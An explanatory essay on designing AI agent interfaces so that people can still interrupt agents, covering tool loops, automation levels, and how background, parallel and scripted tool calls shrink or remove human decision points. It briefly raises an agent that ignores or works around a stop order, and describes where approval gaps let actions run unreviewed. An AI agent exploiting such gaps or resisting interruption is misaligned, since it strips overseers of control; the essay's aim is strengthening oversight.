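# Designing agent interfaces so that human interruption remains possible

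## What a person needs in order to stop an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, query a database, send mail or make a payment. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines agents in much the same way. Nearly half of the tool use it counted was for software engineering, with smaller shares for customer service, sales, finance and online shops.

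Some of an agent's actions change things outside the chat window, and a person may want to stop them partway. A stop button doesn't guarantee that they can, because it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces output, and a second program, the host program, has to act on it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request (a tool call), the host's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

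Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment. The model first outputs a request to read the calendar for a certain week. The host program reads the calendar and adds the entries to the conversation. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a second request, to send the dentist a message, and the host sends it. The cycle ends when the model outputs a reply with no tool call.

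The host program controls what happens between a model's request to use a tool and the tool's execution. A developer can add code there that shows the request to a person and waits for an answer, but skipping this step is less work. Anthropic supplies a ready-made component that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and in *Tool runner (SDK)* it tells developers who want human approval to write their own loop for running tools instead. In Anthropic's kit for building whole agents, the loop runs the calls and feeds back the results without returning control to the developer's code in between, and a request to rework a login system can chain dozens of calls this way. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers and never pass through the developer's program, so only Anthropic can add a pause before they run.

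The loop also helps separate two problems that people easily confuse. The first is whether an agent that is ordered to stop complies, carries on, or works around the order, which researchers discuss under the name corrigibility. The second, which is the subject here, is whether the interface lets a person stop the agent at all. Even a perfectly obedient agent can't be stopped if it finishes before anyone has read the first line of its work. Conversely, a host program can decline to run a call even if the model wouldn't comply with an order to stop, because the model can't run anything by itself. Declining a call does not, however, stop a script that an earlier call has already started on another machine.

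Anthropic's usage study found that the model in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, often stops by itself. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains for this behaviour, and separately advises product developers to build simple ways for users to redirect an agent. Users need these controls even if the training works well, because a model that pauses when it is unsure will not pause before a wrong action it is confident about.

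### Four ways to run a tool call

In synchronous execution, the agent makes one call and waits for its result before doing anything else. For example, it looks up the 9:40 train, finds it full, and only then looks up the 10:10.

In asynchronous execution, the call immediately returns a handle for retrieving the result later, and the work continues while the agent or the user does something else. For example, an agent might request a year of transactions from a bank, receive a job number, and draft a letter to the accountant while the bank prepares the file.

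Background execution is work an agent does outside the conversation the user is looking at. For example, a user might ask for quotes from six removal firms, then open a new chat about dinner while the agent is still filling in the firms' forms.

Batched calls are several calls that launch together or from one script, with no decision by the model or a person between them. An agent that writes a script to rename 300 photos has made a batch. Anthropic's models can also make a batch without a script by including several tool calls in a single reply.

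These categories overlap. The photo script could perfectly well run in the background, and the agent could start it asynchronously.

### The time budget

For an interruption to succeed, a person has to notice that the agent is acting, understand what it is doing, and decide to stop it. The interface then has to deliver the order to the program doing the work, and that program has to halt.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, separates a pilot's task of monitoring an automated system from the task of intervening in it, and describes how each can fail. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the autopilot's go-around mode. The autopilot began trimming the aircraft to climb while the pilots kept trying to land. They knew they were struggling for control but could not work out why, so they did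 not find the right remedy, which was to disengage the autopilot. Pushing on the control stick did not work because the design at that time did not let pilots override the autopilot that way. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

The five steps all take time, so the condition for a successful interruption is an inequality:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to deliver the order + time to halt < time until the effect is permanent*

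Both sides are measured from the start of the action. If the screen doesn't show the action during its first minute, that minute counts as part of the time to notice.

In a hypothetical case, an agent starts sending 40 emails to customers, one every 2 seconds, and every email quotes the wrong price. The user needs 8 seconds to notice, 5 to see what is wrong and 3 to decide to stop the agent. The stop command takes 1 second to reach the mail program, which takes 3 more to halt, for a total of 20 seconds. The first email leaves at second 0 and the tenth at second 18, so the halt takes effect just as the eleventh is about to go, after 10 of the 40 customers have been sent the wrong price.

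When emails go out at a steady rate, as they do here, the number sent is the total time divided by the interval between emails, rounded up, to a maximum of 40. Changing one term at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Emails gone |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 10 |
| One email every 10 seconds | 2 |
| Ten emails every second | 40 |
| Each email waits 10 seconds before it leaves | 5 |
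| Each email waits 30 seconds before it leaves | 0 |
| The program halts instantly instead of in 3 seconds | 9 |
| The program takes 30 seconds to halt | 24 |

The agent's pace matters most here. If it sends 40 emails at ten a second, the last one leaves 3.9 seconds after the first, about 4 seconds before the user notices anything. No improvement to the stop button could prevent any of those emails from being sent.

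A delay before sending works very well if the stop order also clears the mail server's queue. By second 20 the agent has already handed ten emails to the server. If the order stops only the agent, those ten will still go out on schedule, and the figure in the table will be ten instead of zero.

The person spends 16 of the 20 seconds noticing, understanding and deciding. An alert that cut noticing from 8 seconds to 2 would save three customers, while making the halt instant would save only one. What the screen shows therefore deserves at least as much attention as the stop mechanism. The mechanism still matters, because a slow halt does real damage and some programs keep running after a stop order.

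Adding up the times for each step slightly overestimates the total, because people overlap the steps and may reach for the button while still reading. The user's time for each step also varies with the task and with how closely the person was watching. If the median is 20 seconds, half of all attempts take longer, and designers should allow for those slower attempts.

The inequality probably doesn't bind for most tool calls, because somebody can undo them. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by outside developers' agents and judged only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The classifier looked at each call in isolation, so it would miss harm that builds up over a sequence of individually harmless steps.

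In the same study, the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. A user who needs 20 seconds to step in can therefore interrupt a typical turn before it ends. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the agent makes the damaging call, and it can make many calls in 45 seconds.

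### Levels of automation, consent and exception

Engineers were thinking about how to divide control between people and computers long before language models. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and theirs is the version that most later work uses. In it, the computer does one of the following:

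1. offers no help, so that the person decides and does everything;
2. offers the full set of possible actions;
3. narrows the set to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out that suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts;
7. acts, and then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to;
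10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for interruption. At level 5, called management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if a person agrees. From level 6 upwards, called management by exception, the automation acts unless a person objects. Airliners use both. The Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it, which is management by consent. For much of the rest of the flight, the flight management computer follows its stored route, and the pilots step in only if they want something different.

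The two arrangements differ in what happens when nobody answers. If the user with the 40 emails is away, an agent under consent sends none of them and the customers wait, while an agent under exception sends all 40. Consent in effect removes the deadline from the right-hand side of the inequality, because the action cannot become permanent before the person replies. The person still has to understand what they are agreeing to. At level 6, the deadline is at least the length of the veto window, which a designer can choose. At level 7 and above, the deadline depends on what the affected system allows, and it is zero for an email with no sending delay.

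A British code of practice for small autonomous ships, reproduced in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), applies this same boundary in practice. A ship under "Directed" control acts only on a command or with permission. Under "Delegated" control, it reports what it intends to do and acts unless the operator objects within a set time. Under "Monitored" control, it acts and reports afterwards. The code allows different functions aboard one ship to have different levels. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly noted that a system can be highly automated in gathering and analysing information but much less so in choosing or carrying out an action. An agent can therefore have different levels for different tasks, such as level 7 for reading files and level 5 for making payments.

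*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard for human factors in design, advises that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. This is level 4, which stops short of letting the automation act with the user's consent. In the email case, the agent would write the drafts and the user would send them. The FAA's minimum requirements for automated systems in general also include a manual override and enough information to keep the user aware of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

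The scale leaves out time, and so doesn't address how a person is supposed to know when to object. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods criticised the levels and much of the research around them for this omission. They trace management by exception to the factory. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Taylor wanted managers to receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and unusually bad results. From the mid-1970s, automation researchers put a computer in the assistant's place. The scheme assumes that the assistant can recognise an exception.

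It is often hard to judge whether an agent needs to be stopped. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is not handling it well. A bounced email is an anomaly, and a competent agent may deal with it unaided. If the agent then keeps guessing new addresses for the same customer, that is an exception. The user can't tell from the first bounce which of the two they are facing. Waiting for a second and a third makes the judgement safer but leaves less time in which stopping would still help, a trade-off that most theories of supervisory control acknowledge. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing, did not know how their own actions would interfere with its automatic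 corrections, and often let problems grow.

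## How asynchronous, background and batched calls remove the chance to step in

When the host program shows a person a tool call before running it, that person has a decision point, a chance to decline the call. Some faster ways of running calls remove these decision points, while others only make it easy for a developer to leave them out.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete former customers from a database. The agent selects the 200 people who haven't logged in for two years, but 30 of them still order by telephone. The way the agent runs the deletions determines how many chances the user has to catch the mistake.

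| How the deletions run | Decision points | Most records one mistaken approval can delete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, with a prompt before each | 200 | 1 |
| In parallel groups of 20, with one prompt per group | 10 | 20 |
| From one script, with one prompt for the script | 1 | 200 |
| In the background, under an earlier permission | 0 after launch | 200 |

With a prompt before each deletion, the user sees one request at a time. The user can't judge a request that contains only a record number, so the host program also has to look up the customer's name and last order. If it does, and the records come in random order, the user sees the first telephone customer at the sixth or seventh prompt on average. The user can then stop the job and correct the rule before the agent deletes any record it shouldn't. However, 200 prompts at 5 seconds each take almost 17 minutes, and the model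 has to run again after every one.

### Several calls in one reply

Claude models make parallel calls by default when a request benefits from several tools. According to Anthropic's developer page *Parallel tool use*, the host program decides whether to run the calls in a reply all at once, one after another, or in some mixture. The host can also decline a single call by returning a result marked as an error, with a short explanation. Parallel calling therefore still lets the host check each call before it runs, and a host could show 20 separate approval prompts for a group of 20 calls.

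But in a parallel group, the model commits to all 20 calls before it sees any of the results. If the first deletion returns a warning that the customer has an open order, a model making one call at a time may stop and ask about it. In a parallel group, it reads that warning only after the other 19 calls have run. And if the host starts all 20 at once, a user who sees the first one go wrong has no time to stop the rest.

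Running the calls one after another restores the gap between them. Anthropic suggests this for tools that have side effects or depend on each other. It requires it for the tools Claude uses to operate a computer or a browser, where the host must also stop at the first failure. A developer can go further and limit Claude to one call per reply. For developers who want more parallel calls, Anthropic also supplies wording for the model's instructions that tells it to err on the side of making them. Its examples are reading files and listing folders, where a mistake does little harm.

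In the database case, the user gets ten prompts, each listing 20 customers. This is arguably better than single prompts, because an average list contains three telephone customers, whose recent orders stand out beside 17 people who have bought nothing for years. But a single button for the whole group doesn't let the user treat those three differently. The user needs to be able to untick their rows or, better, reject the group and fix the rule.

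A developer can also combine several tool calls into one. Anthropic has published an example of a "batch tool" that only invokes other tools, several at the same time. A host that prompts once per tool call would prompt only once for the whole batch.

### Scripts that call tools

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools, instead of requesting each call itself. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how this works in the Claude API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models:

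1. The model writes Python code in which each tool appears as a function. The code can loop over a list and make choices based on what a tool returns.
2. Anthropic runs the code in a container, an isolated environment on its own servers.
3. When the code reaches a call to one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the API sends the host program a request with the tool's name and inputs.
4. The host runs the tool and returns the result. The code resumes where it paused. The result goes to the code and stays out of the text that the model reads.
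5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code finishes, and the model then receives only its final output.

This design still lets the host give users a chance to step in. A loop that deletes 200 records sends the host 200 requests, and the host can show an approval prompt before answering any of them. The first response also contains the code, so the host can show the user the whole script before answering its first call. But the API doesn't require either step, so a host that answers every request automatically will carry out all 200 deletions without showing anyone anything.

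The host has to reply within 270 seconds, which Anthropic rounds to about 4 minutes. That is enough time for a user at the screen but not for one in a meeting. After the deadline, the pending call fails with a timeout error inside the code, and Claude typically tries it again. If the host has been holding the call back, silence counts as a refusal. But if the user approves after five minutes and the host then runs the call, Claude's retry may run it a second time. This is harmless when the call deletes a record but not when it pays an invoice, so a host should discard approvals that arrive after the deadline.

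Refusing a call doesn't necessarily end the job. The host returns the refusal to the code as an error, and what happens next depends on how the model wrote that code before anyone objected. If the loop skips past errors, a person who refuses the seventh deletion is then asked to approve the eighth.

A user who realises at the seventh record that the rule catches telephone customers can't tell the model until the script ends. While the script is waiting, the API accepts only tool results from the host, with no accompanying text. After an ordinary tool call, the host can add a message from the user below the results. The host could write the correction into a tool result, but the result goes to a Python loop, which can't interpret it. The practical option is to refuse every remaining call, let the script finish, and then explain the problem.

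Developers choose which tools a script may call through a field in each tool's definition, `allowed_callers`. It has three settings:

- `direct`, which is also the default if the developer leaves the field out, guides the model to call the tool itself.
- The name of the code execution tool guides the model to call it only from a script.
- Both values together permit either route.

A tool therefore stays out of scripts until a developer opts it in. A cautious developer could open the customer search to scripts and leave deletion at `direct`. Every request that reaches the host has a `caller` field, which records whether the call came from the model or from a script, and which script. The host can use this field to apply a stricter rule to scripted deletions than to direct ones. Anthropic lists tools that need immediate user feedback between calls as poorly suited to scripts.

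OpenAI's version works similarly but uses JavaScript instead of Python. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the program pauses whenever it needs a tool that the developer's application runs. An approval policy can also pause the program until someone approves a call to a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI still recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval. It tells developers to check permissions on every call and to require approval for high-impact actions, whether the model calls the tool directly or through a program.

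*Code Mode*, from the container software company Docker, describes a feature that hides most of an agent's separate tools from the model and gives it one tool that runs a JavaScript script instead. Docker's software checks permissions when the model asks to run the script, but the calls inside the script then run with no further checks or prompts. One approval therefore covers everything the script might do, including actions that the user's own rules would otherwise have blocked. Docker warns about this and advises developers to consider whether it is acceptable before they turn the feature on for an agent with destructive tools.

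The terminal shows Code Mode users the script, then each inner call with its status and result as it happens. Users can't decline an individual call, though, and if one of several parallel calls fails, the software doesn't roll back the others. On the ten-level automation scale, a script as a whole is at level 5, while each deletion inside it is closer to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

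A developer can end up with the same arrangement on the Claude API without using any feature by that name. Anthropic describes an alternative in which the developer's own application runs the model's code, with the tools available as local functions. The host then receives a single call to run code, so the developer must build any pause before the individual deletions into the functions.

Unlike the earlier prompts, the single prompt for a script shows the user a loop and perhaps a condition such as "last login more than two years ago", but no customer names. If the script does the searching as well as the deleting, neither the user nor the model has seen the 200 names when the user approves it. The user has to judge the rule without its results, and its flaw only becomes obvious when the user sees that it selects somebody who ordered last week. A host could fix much of this by having the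 agent run the search first, show the list, and ask for approval of a script that deletes exactly those records.

### Subagents in the background

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts for a side task. It has its own conversation, makes its own tool calls and returns a summary. By default, subagents that the main conversation starts in Claude Code run in the background, and up to 20 can run at once. One command has Claude split a large change to a program among 5 to 30 subagents.

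According to Anthropic's current documentation, when a background subagent reaches a call that needs permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the user's main session and names the subagent. If the user approves, the subagent continues. If the user presses Esc, Claude Code denies that one call and the subagent keeps working. Elsewhere in the program, Esc interrupts Claude in the middle of its turn, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. A user who presses Esc at a subagent's prompt, meaning to stop the whole task, therefore denies only one call.

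Older descriptions of Claude Code differ because the program has changed. An earlier copy of the same documentation, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, says that before version 2.1.186 the program automatically denied any call by a background subagent that would have needed a prompt. Version 2.1.198 then made the background the default. The old rule kept the database safe, but a subagent couldn't finish a job that required even one approval.

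A subagent moved to the background therefore still prompts the user, unless permissions the user has already given remove those prompts. A subagent normally inherits the permission mode of the main conversation. If that mode skips prompts, accepts file edits automatically or hands the decision to an automated reviewer, the subagent gets the same mode, and Claude Code ignores any stricter setting in the subagent's own definition. Anthropic also notes that when the user answers a subagent's prompt with a choice that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. Such an answer at the first of 200 deletions could remove the user's chance to decide on the other 199.

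The user also sees less of what led to the prompt. It appears in the middle of their current discussion with the main agent, while the steps that led to it are in the subagent's separate transcript. Even calls in the main conversation can be easy to miss. By default, Claude Code collapses MCP calls to outside services into one line, such as "Called slack 3 times", which the user can expand with a keyboard shortcut.

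### Sessions nobody has open

Users can put whole sessions in the background too. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen that lists these sessions, one per row, with a short summary of what each is doing. The sessions keep running after the user closes the screen and the terminal. Subagents that a session starts don't get their own rows.

While a session is working, the text in its row updates at most once every 15 seconds. At ten deletions a second, the agent would clear all 200 records in 20 seconds, and the row might change once or twice in that time. Updating every 15 seconds is adequate for a task that takes half an hour, but a fast task could be mostly finished before a person sees a change and can stop it.

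The screen puts sessions that need an answer near the top, and while it is open, Claude Code also sends a notification when a session starts waiting. The user can then open a small panel to read what the session wants to run. This works well for requests that need approval, but a session that already has permission to delete records never waits for approval to delete them, and its row shows the same animated "working" icon as a session that is doing what the user wanted. Anthropic makes users accept a disclaimer before they first start a background session that skips all prompts.

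OpenAI offers something similar for individual requests to its models, called background mode. A request returns immediately, and the developer's program checks back for the result. A background request keeps running if the connection is cut, whereas an ordinary request ends.

Scheduled tasks leave the least chance to step in, because the user may be absent even when the task starts. A cloud scheduled task in Claude Code is a saved prompt that runs at set times, or when another program or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub triggers it. It runs on Anthropic's servers by default, so the user's laptop can be closed. The task can use every outside service the user has connected unless they remove some, and Anthropic says this includes making changes in those services. Messages it sends and changes it makes appear under the user's name.

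An earlier version of the documentation described runs as having no approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a run on its cloud now normally begins in a mode where an automated reviewer allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The run still stops for a person in some cases, such as when an action matches a rule that the user or their organisation has set to always ask, or when the reviewer has repeatedly blocked actions. The prompt then waits in the run's session until somebody opens that session and answers.

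If the customer clean-up ran this way every night, the user would have written the rule once, perhaps months earlier, and nobody would have seen each night's list of deletions beforehand. The saved prompt assigns the task, but Anthropic specifies that it can't serve as approval for actions during the run. With an "always ask" rule on deletion, the run would stop at the first record and the user would find the request in the morning. Without that rule, if the reviewer allowed the deletions, the user would first see them in the run's history. A run listed there without an error ended without a reported failure, but the agent may still have deleted the wrong customers.

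### Why designers choose these styles

The simplest reason to run agents in the background is that people have other things to do. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* promotes background sessions as a way to start several agents and step in only when one needs an answer, without juggling terminal windows. OpenAI says it offers a background mode because its reasoning models can take several minutes on a hard problem, and a connection may time out before they finish. Subagents also keep long output, such as test results, out of the main conversation.

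Developers use scripts to save money and time. They pay for models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and in ordinary tool use the model has to read each result before it can request the next call. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, which launched the feature in November 2025, gives the example of finding out which members of a 20-person team have overspent on travel. If the model calls the tools directly, it has to read more than 2,000 expense items. A script adds them up and returns only the names of the two or three people who overspent. Running 20 calls from one script also avoids at least 19 runs of the model, each of which takes between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds.

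Anthropic has measured the savings on several kinds of work:

| Work | Effect of adding scripted calls |
| --- | --- |
| Project management benchmark with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens, same accuracy |
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens on average |
| Two web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens, 11% better performance on average |
| Customer service benchmark with one or two calls per turn | About 8% higher cost, same scores |

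These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they measure tokens and task scores, not whether a person could have stepped in.

They also don't show that saving tokens requires removing the person. The savings come from running the model less often and giving it less to read. On the Claude API, a paused script sends its request to the host program without running the model, so a host that asks the user at each pause keeps nearly all of the token savings. The script runs more slowly because it waits for a human, and the user still spends 17 minutes clicking. The reason to prompt only once per script is therefore to save people's time, but a host can save much of that time by approving reads automatically and stopping only at calls that change something.

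The 8% increase comes from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. When an agent makes only one or two calls per turn and needs to think about each result, a script saves no round trips, but the developer still pays for writing and starting it. Anthropic therefore advises against scripts for strictly sequential work. For customer service agents, which can cancel bookings and issue refunds, direct calls are both cheaper and easier to interrupt.

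## Approving actions beforehand, or watching and interrupting

Designers disagree about whether agents should normally be managed by consent or by exception. Supporters of consent want a person to approve any consequential action before the agent takes it. Supporters of exception think that a person only needs to be able to step in, and that constant requests for approval make people worse at doing so.

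### The case for asking first

Suppose a small charity lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent misreads an invoice for £1,200 as £12,000 while the treasurer is on a train with no signal. If the agent needs approval first, the payment waits and the supplier gets its money a day late. If the agent pays unless somebody objects, the charity has to ask the supplier to return £10,800. Supporters of requiring approval accept that delays have drawbacks, but this delay ends when the treasurer gets off the train, while the charity may never recover the overpayment.

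They also don't treat silence as an answer. The treasurer may have stayed silent because she agreed, was asleep, or never saw the message, and the host program can't determine which.

Approval also makes responsibility clearer. If an auditor asks why the charity paid £12,000, the log records who approved the payment and what they approved. If the treasurer was only supposed to watch, the log shows only that nobody stopped it. But approval clarifies responsibility only if the prompt displayed the payment details, because a treasurer who approved a script called "pay_invoices" didn't meaningfully agree to pay £12,000.

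Few people want a prompt before every action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer much as a person would, recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It lists money transfers, deletion, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and says designers should explicitly choose some oversight for each, though not necessarily the same kind.

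Many practitioners make similar distinctions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly all of the 107 were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds, while 56% would never give an agent administrator rights and 23% would never let one delete files. About 22% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time. The respondents were volunteers, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

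### Manual mode and plan approval

Claude Code's Manual mode puts the consent view into practice. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, only reads run without asking in this mode. Claude Code waits for an answer before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic recommends Manual for sensitive work and for people who want to review every action.

Manual used to be the starting mode for everyone. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, the built-in start for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Manual remains the default in a few settings:

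- organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records;
- runs that a developer launches with the command `claude -p` or through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents;
- sessions where auto mode is unavailable, for example because an administrator has turned it off.

Runs started with `claude -p` are often unattended. In these runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has already allowed it with a rule or written code to answer the request. A developer who forgets to add a rule may return to an unfinished job, but supporters of prior approval prefer that to an action nobody approved.

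Even auto mode keeps one prompt of this sort. If Claude tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the terminal by default shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If the time runs out, Claude Code denies the command, whereas a veto window would let the deletion go ahead. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

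Where auto mode is available, the prompt for a shell command in Manual mode usually includes an option to approve the command and switch the whole session to auto. In September 2026, sessions on Anthropic's cloud didn't offer Manual mode, because they approved file edits in advance in every mode. If a session runs on the user's own computer, the user can choose Manual mode and answer its prompts from a phone.

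Plan approval asks for consent earlier and to more at once. In plan mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project, and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan before answering, and Claude Code normally blocks changes to the project's files until the user approves it. The user then has three choices:

1. approve the plan and let Claude carry it out in auto mode;
2. approve the plan but review each edit;
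3. keep planning, and tell Claude what to change.

The first choice ends management by consent for most of the job. It's also easy to approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab leaves plan mode during planning but approves the plan at the approval prompt. A user who wants to back out at the prompt has to press Esc first. If the user started an interactive terminal session with the option to bypass permissions, Claude Code still instructs Claude to plan without editing, but it doesn't block edits that Claude attempts anyway.

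### The case for being able to step in

Anthropic is the most prominent advocate of the other view. It argued in its February 2026 usage study that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action.

Attention is limited, so a person who answers 100 routine prompts has less left for the one that matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve, and the software developer Willison agrees that this fatigue is real.

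A person who watches can also see where the work is heading, which is hard to judge from one request at a time. Suppose an agent is repairing part of a program that its user plans to throw away. Each edit is sensible, so the user has no reason to refuse it, but someone following the work would tell the agent to leave that part alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, three systems that let people review and steer an agent during a task. The studies found better performance than with fully autonomous agents, which supports involving a person but doesn't show that steering works better than approving actions beforehand.

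Finally, most mistakes are easy to fix. If only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, then when a person approves every action, more than 99% of those approvals are for actions that somebody could undo later. Supporters of approval beforehand can answer that agents should therefore ask less often, but should still ask before taking the irreversible actions.

### What Anthropic's usage figures show

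The usage study is the best evidence for the exception view. It compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, at a time when the program required approval for each action by default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

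Interruptions did not fall as auto-approval rose, as they should have if experienced users had simply stopped caring. Anthropic infers that these users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The two rates are also group averages, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Some experienced users might approve everything and never look, while others watch closely and interrupt often.

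The most experienced users are also unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the common ones:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
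| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
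| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

There is no separate category for preventing damage, although some of the corrections surely did prevent it. At least 19% of the interruptions had more to do with the user's plans than with any mistake by the agent. People seem to interrupt largely to steer the agent, so the 9% figure is a poor measure of how many accidents they prevent.

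The interruption rate is even less informative about the accidents users miss. Suppose users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and 60 of those interruptions were needed. If another 40 turns also needed interrupting, users missed 40% of the turns that did. If no other turns needed it, they missed none. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases. Someone would have to judge the uninterrupted turns to distinguish the two, and the study doesn't include such a measure.

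The rate also combines very different kinds of turn. The median turn length changed only slightly, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

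All of this data comes from one provider, and the Claude Code figures are overwhelmingly about programming, where users can run a program to test it, compare versions and review changes before release. Anthropic expects the shift towards monitoring to be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic couldn't manually inspect the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so the reasons in the table rest on Claude's judgement. The default has also changed since then. A new user who starts in auto mode today never has to decide to stop approving actions, so the 20% and 40% figures probably no longer describe current use.

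### What the EU AI Act requires

Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require human approval of every action, because it expects such a rule to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that advice, since it sells agents that run longer when nobody has to approve each step. But the European Union's AI Act, which became law before the study, takes a fairly similar approach.

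The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and some safety components of medical devices. An agent that tidies a shop's customer database would probably fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure.

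Stopping an agent instantly may not leave it in a "safe state". If an agent is moving a company's files to a new server and deletes each original after copying it, an instant stop could leave the files split between the two servers and staff unsure where to look. A stop that finishes the current file and lists what has moved would come closer to meeting the requirement.

The general rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act leans towards having a person watch and intervene when needed, because it does not require them to approve each action. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Approval prompts alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, since it also requires monitoring and a way to stop the system. But oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so approval could still be required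 where the stakes are high.

The Act does require prior approval for one use, remote biometric identification, such as a network of cameras that recognises faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The cameras can keep matching faces without approval, because the rule applies only when a match would have consequences for a person. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match could do serious harm in these areas.

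None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

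### Approving a task with hundreds of steps

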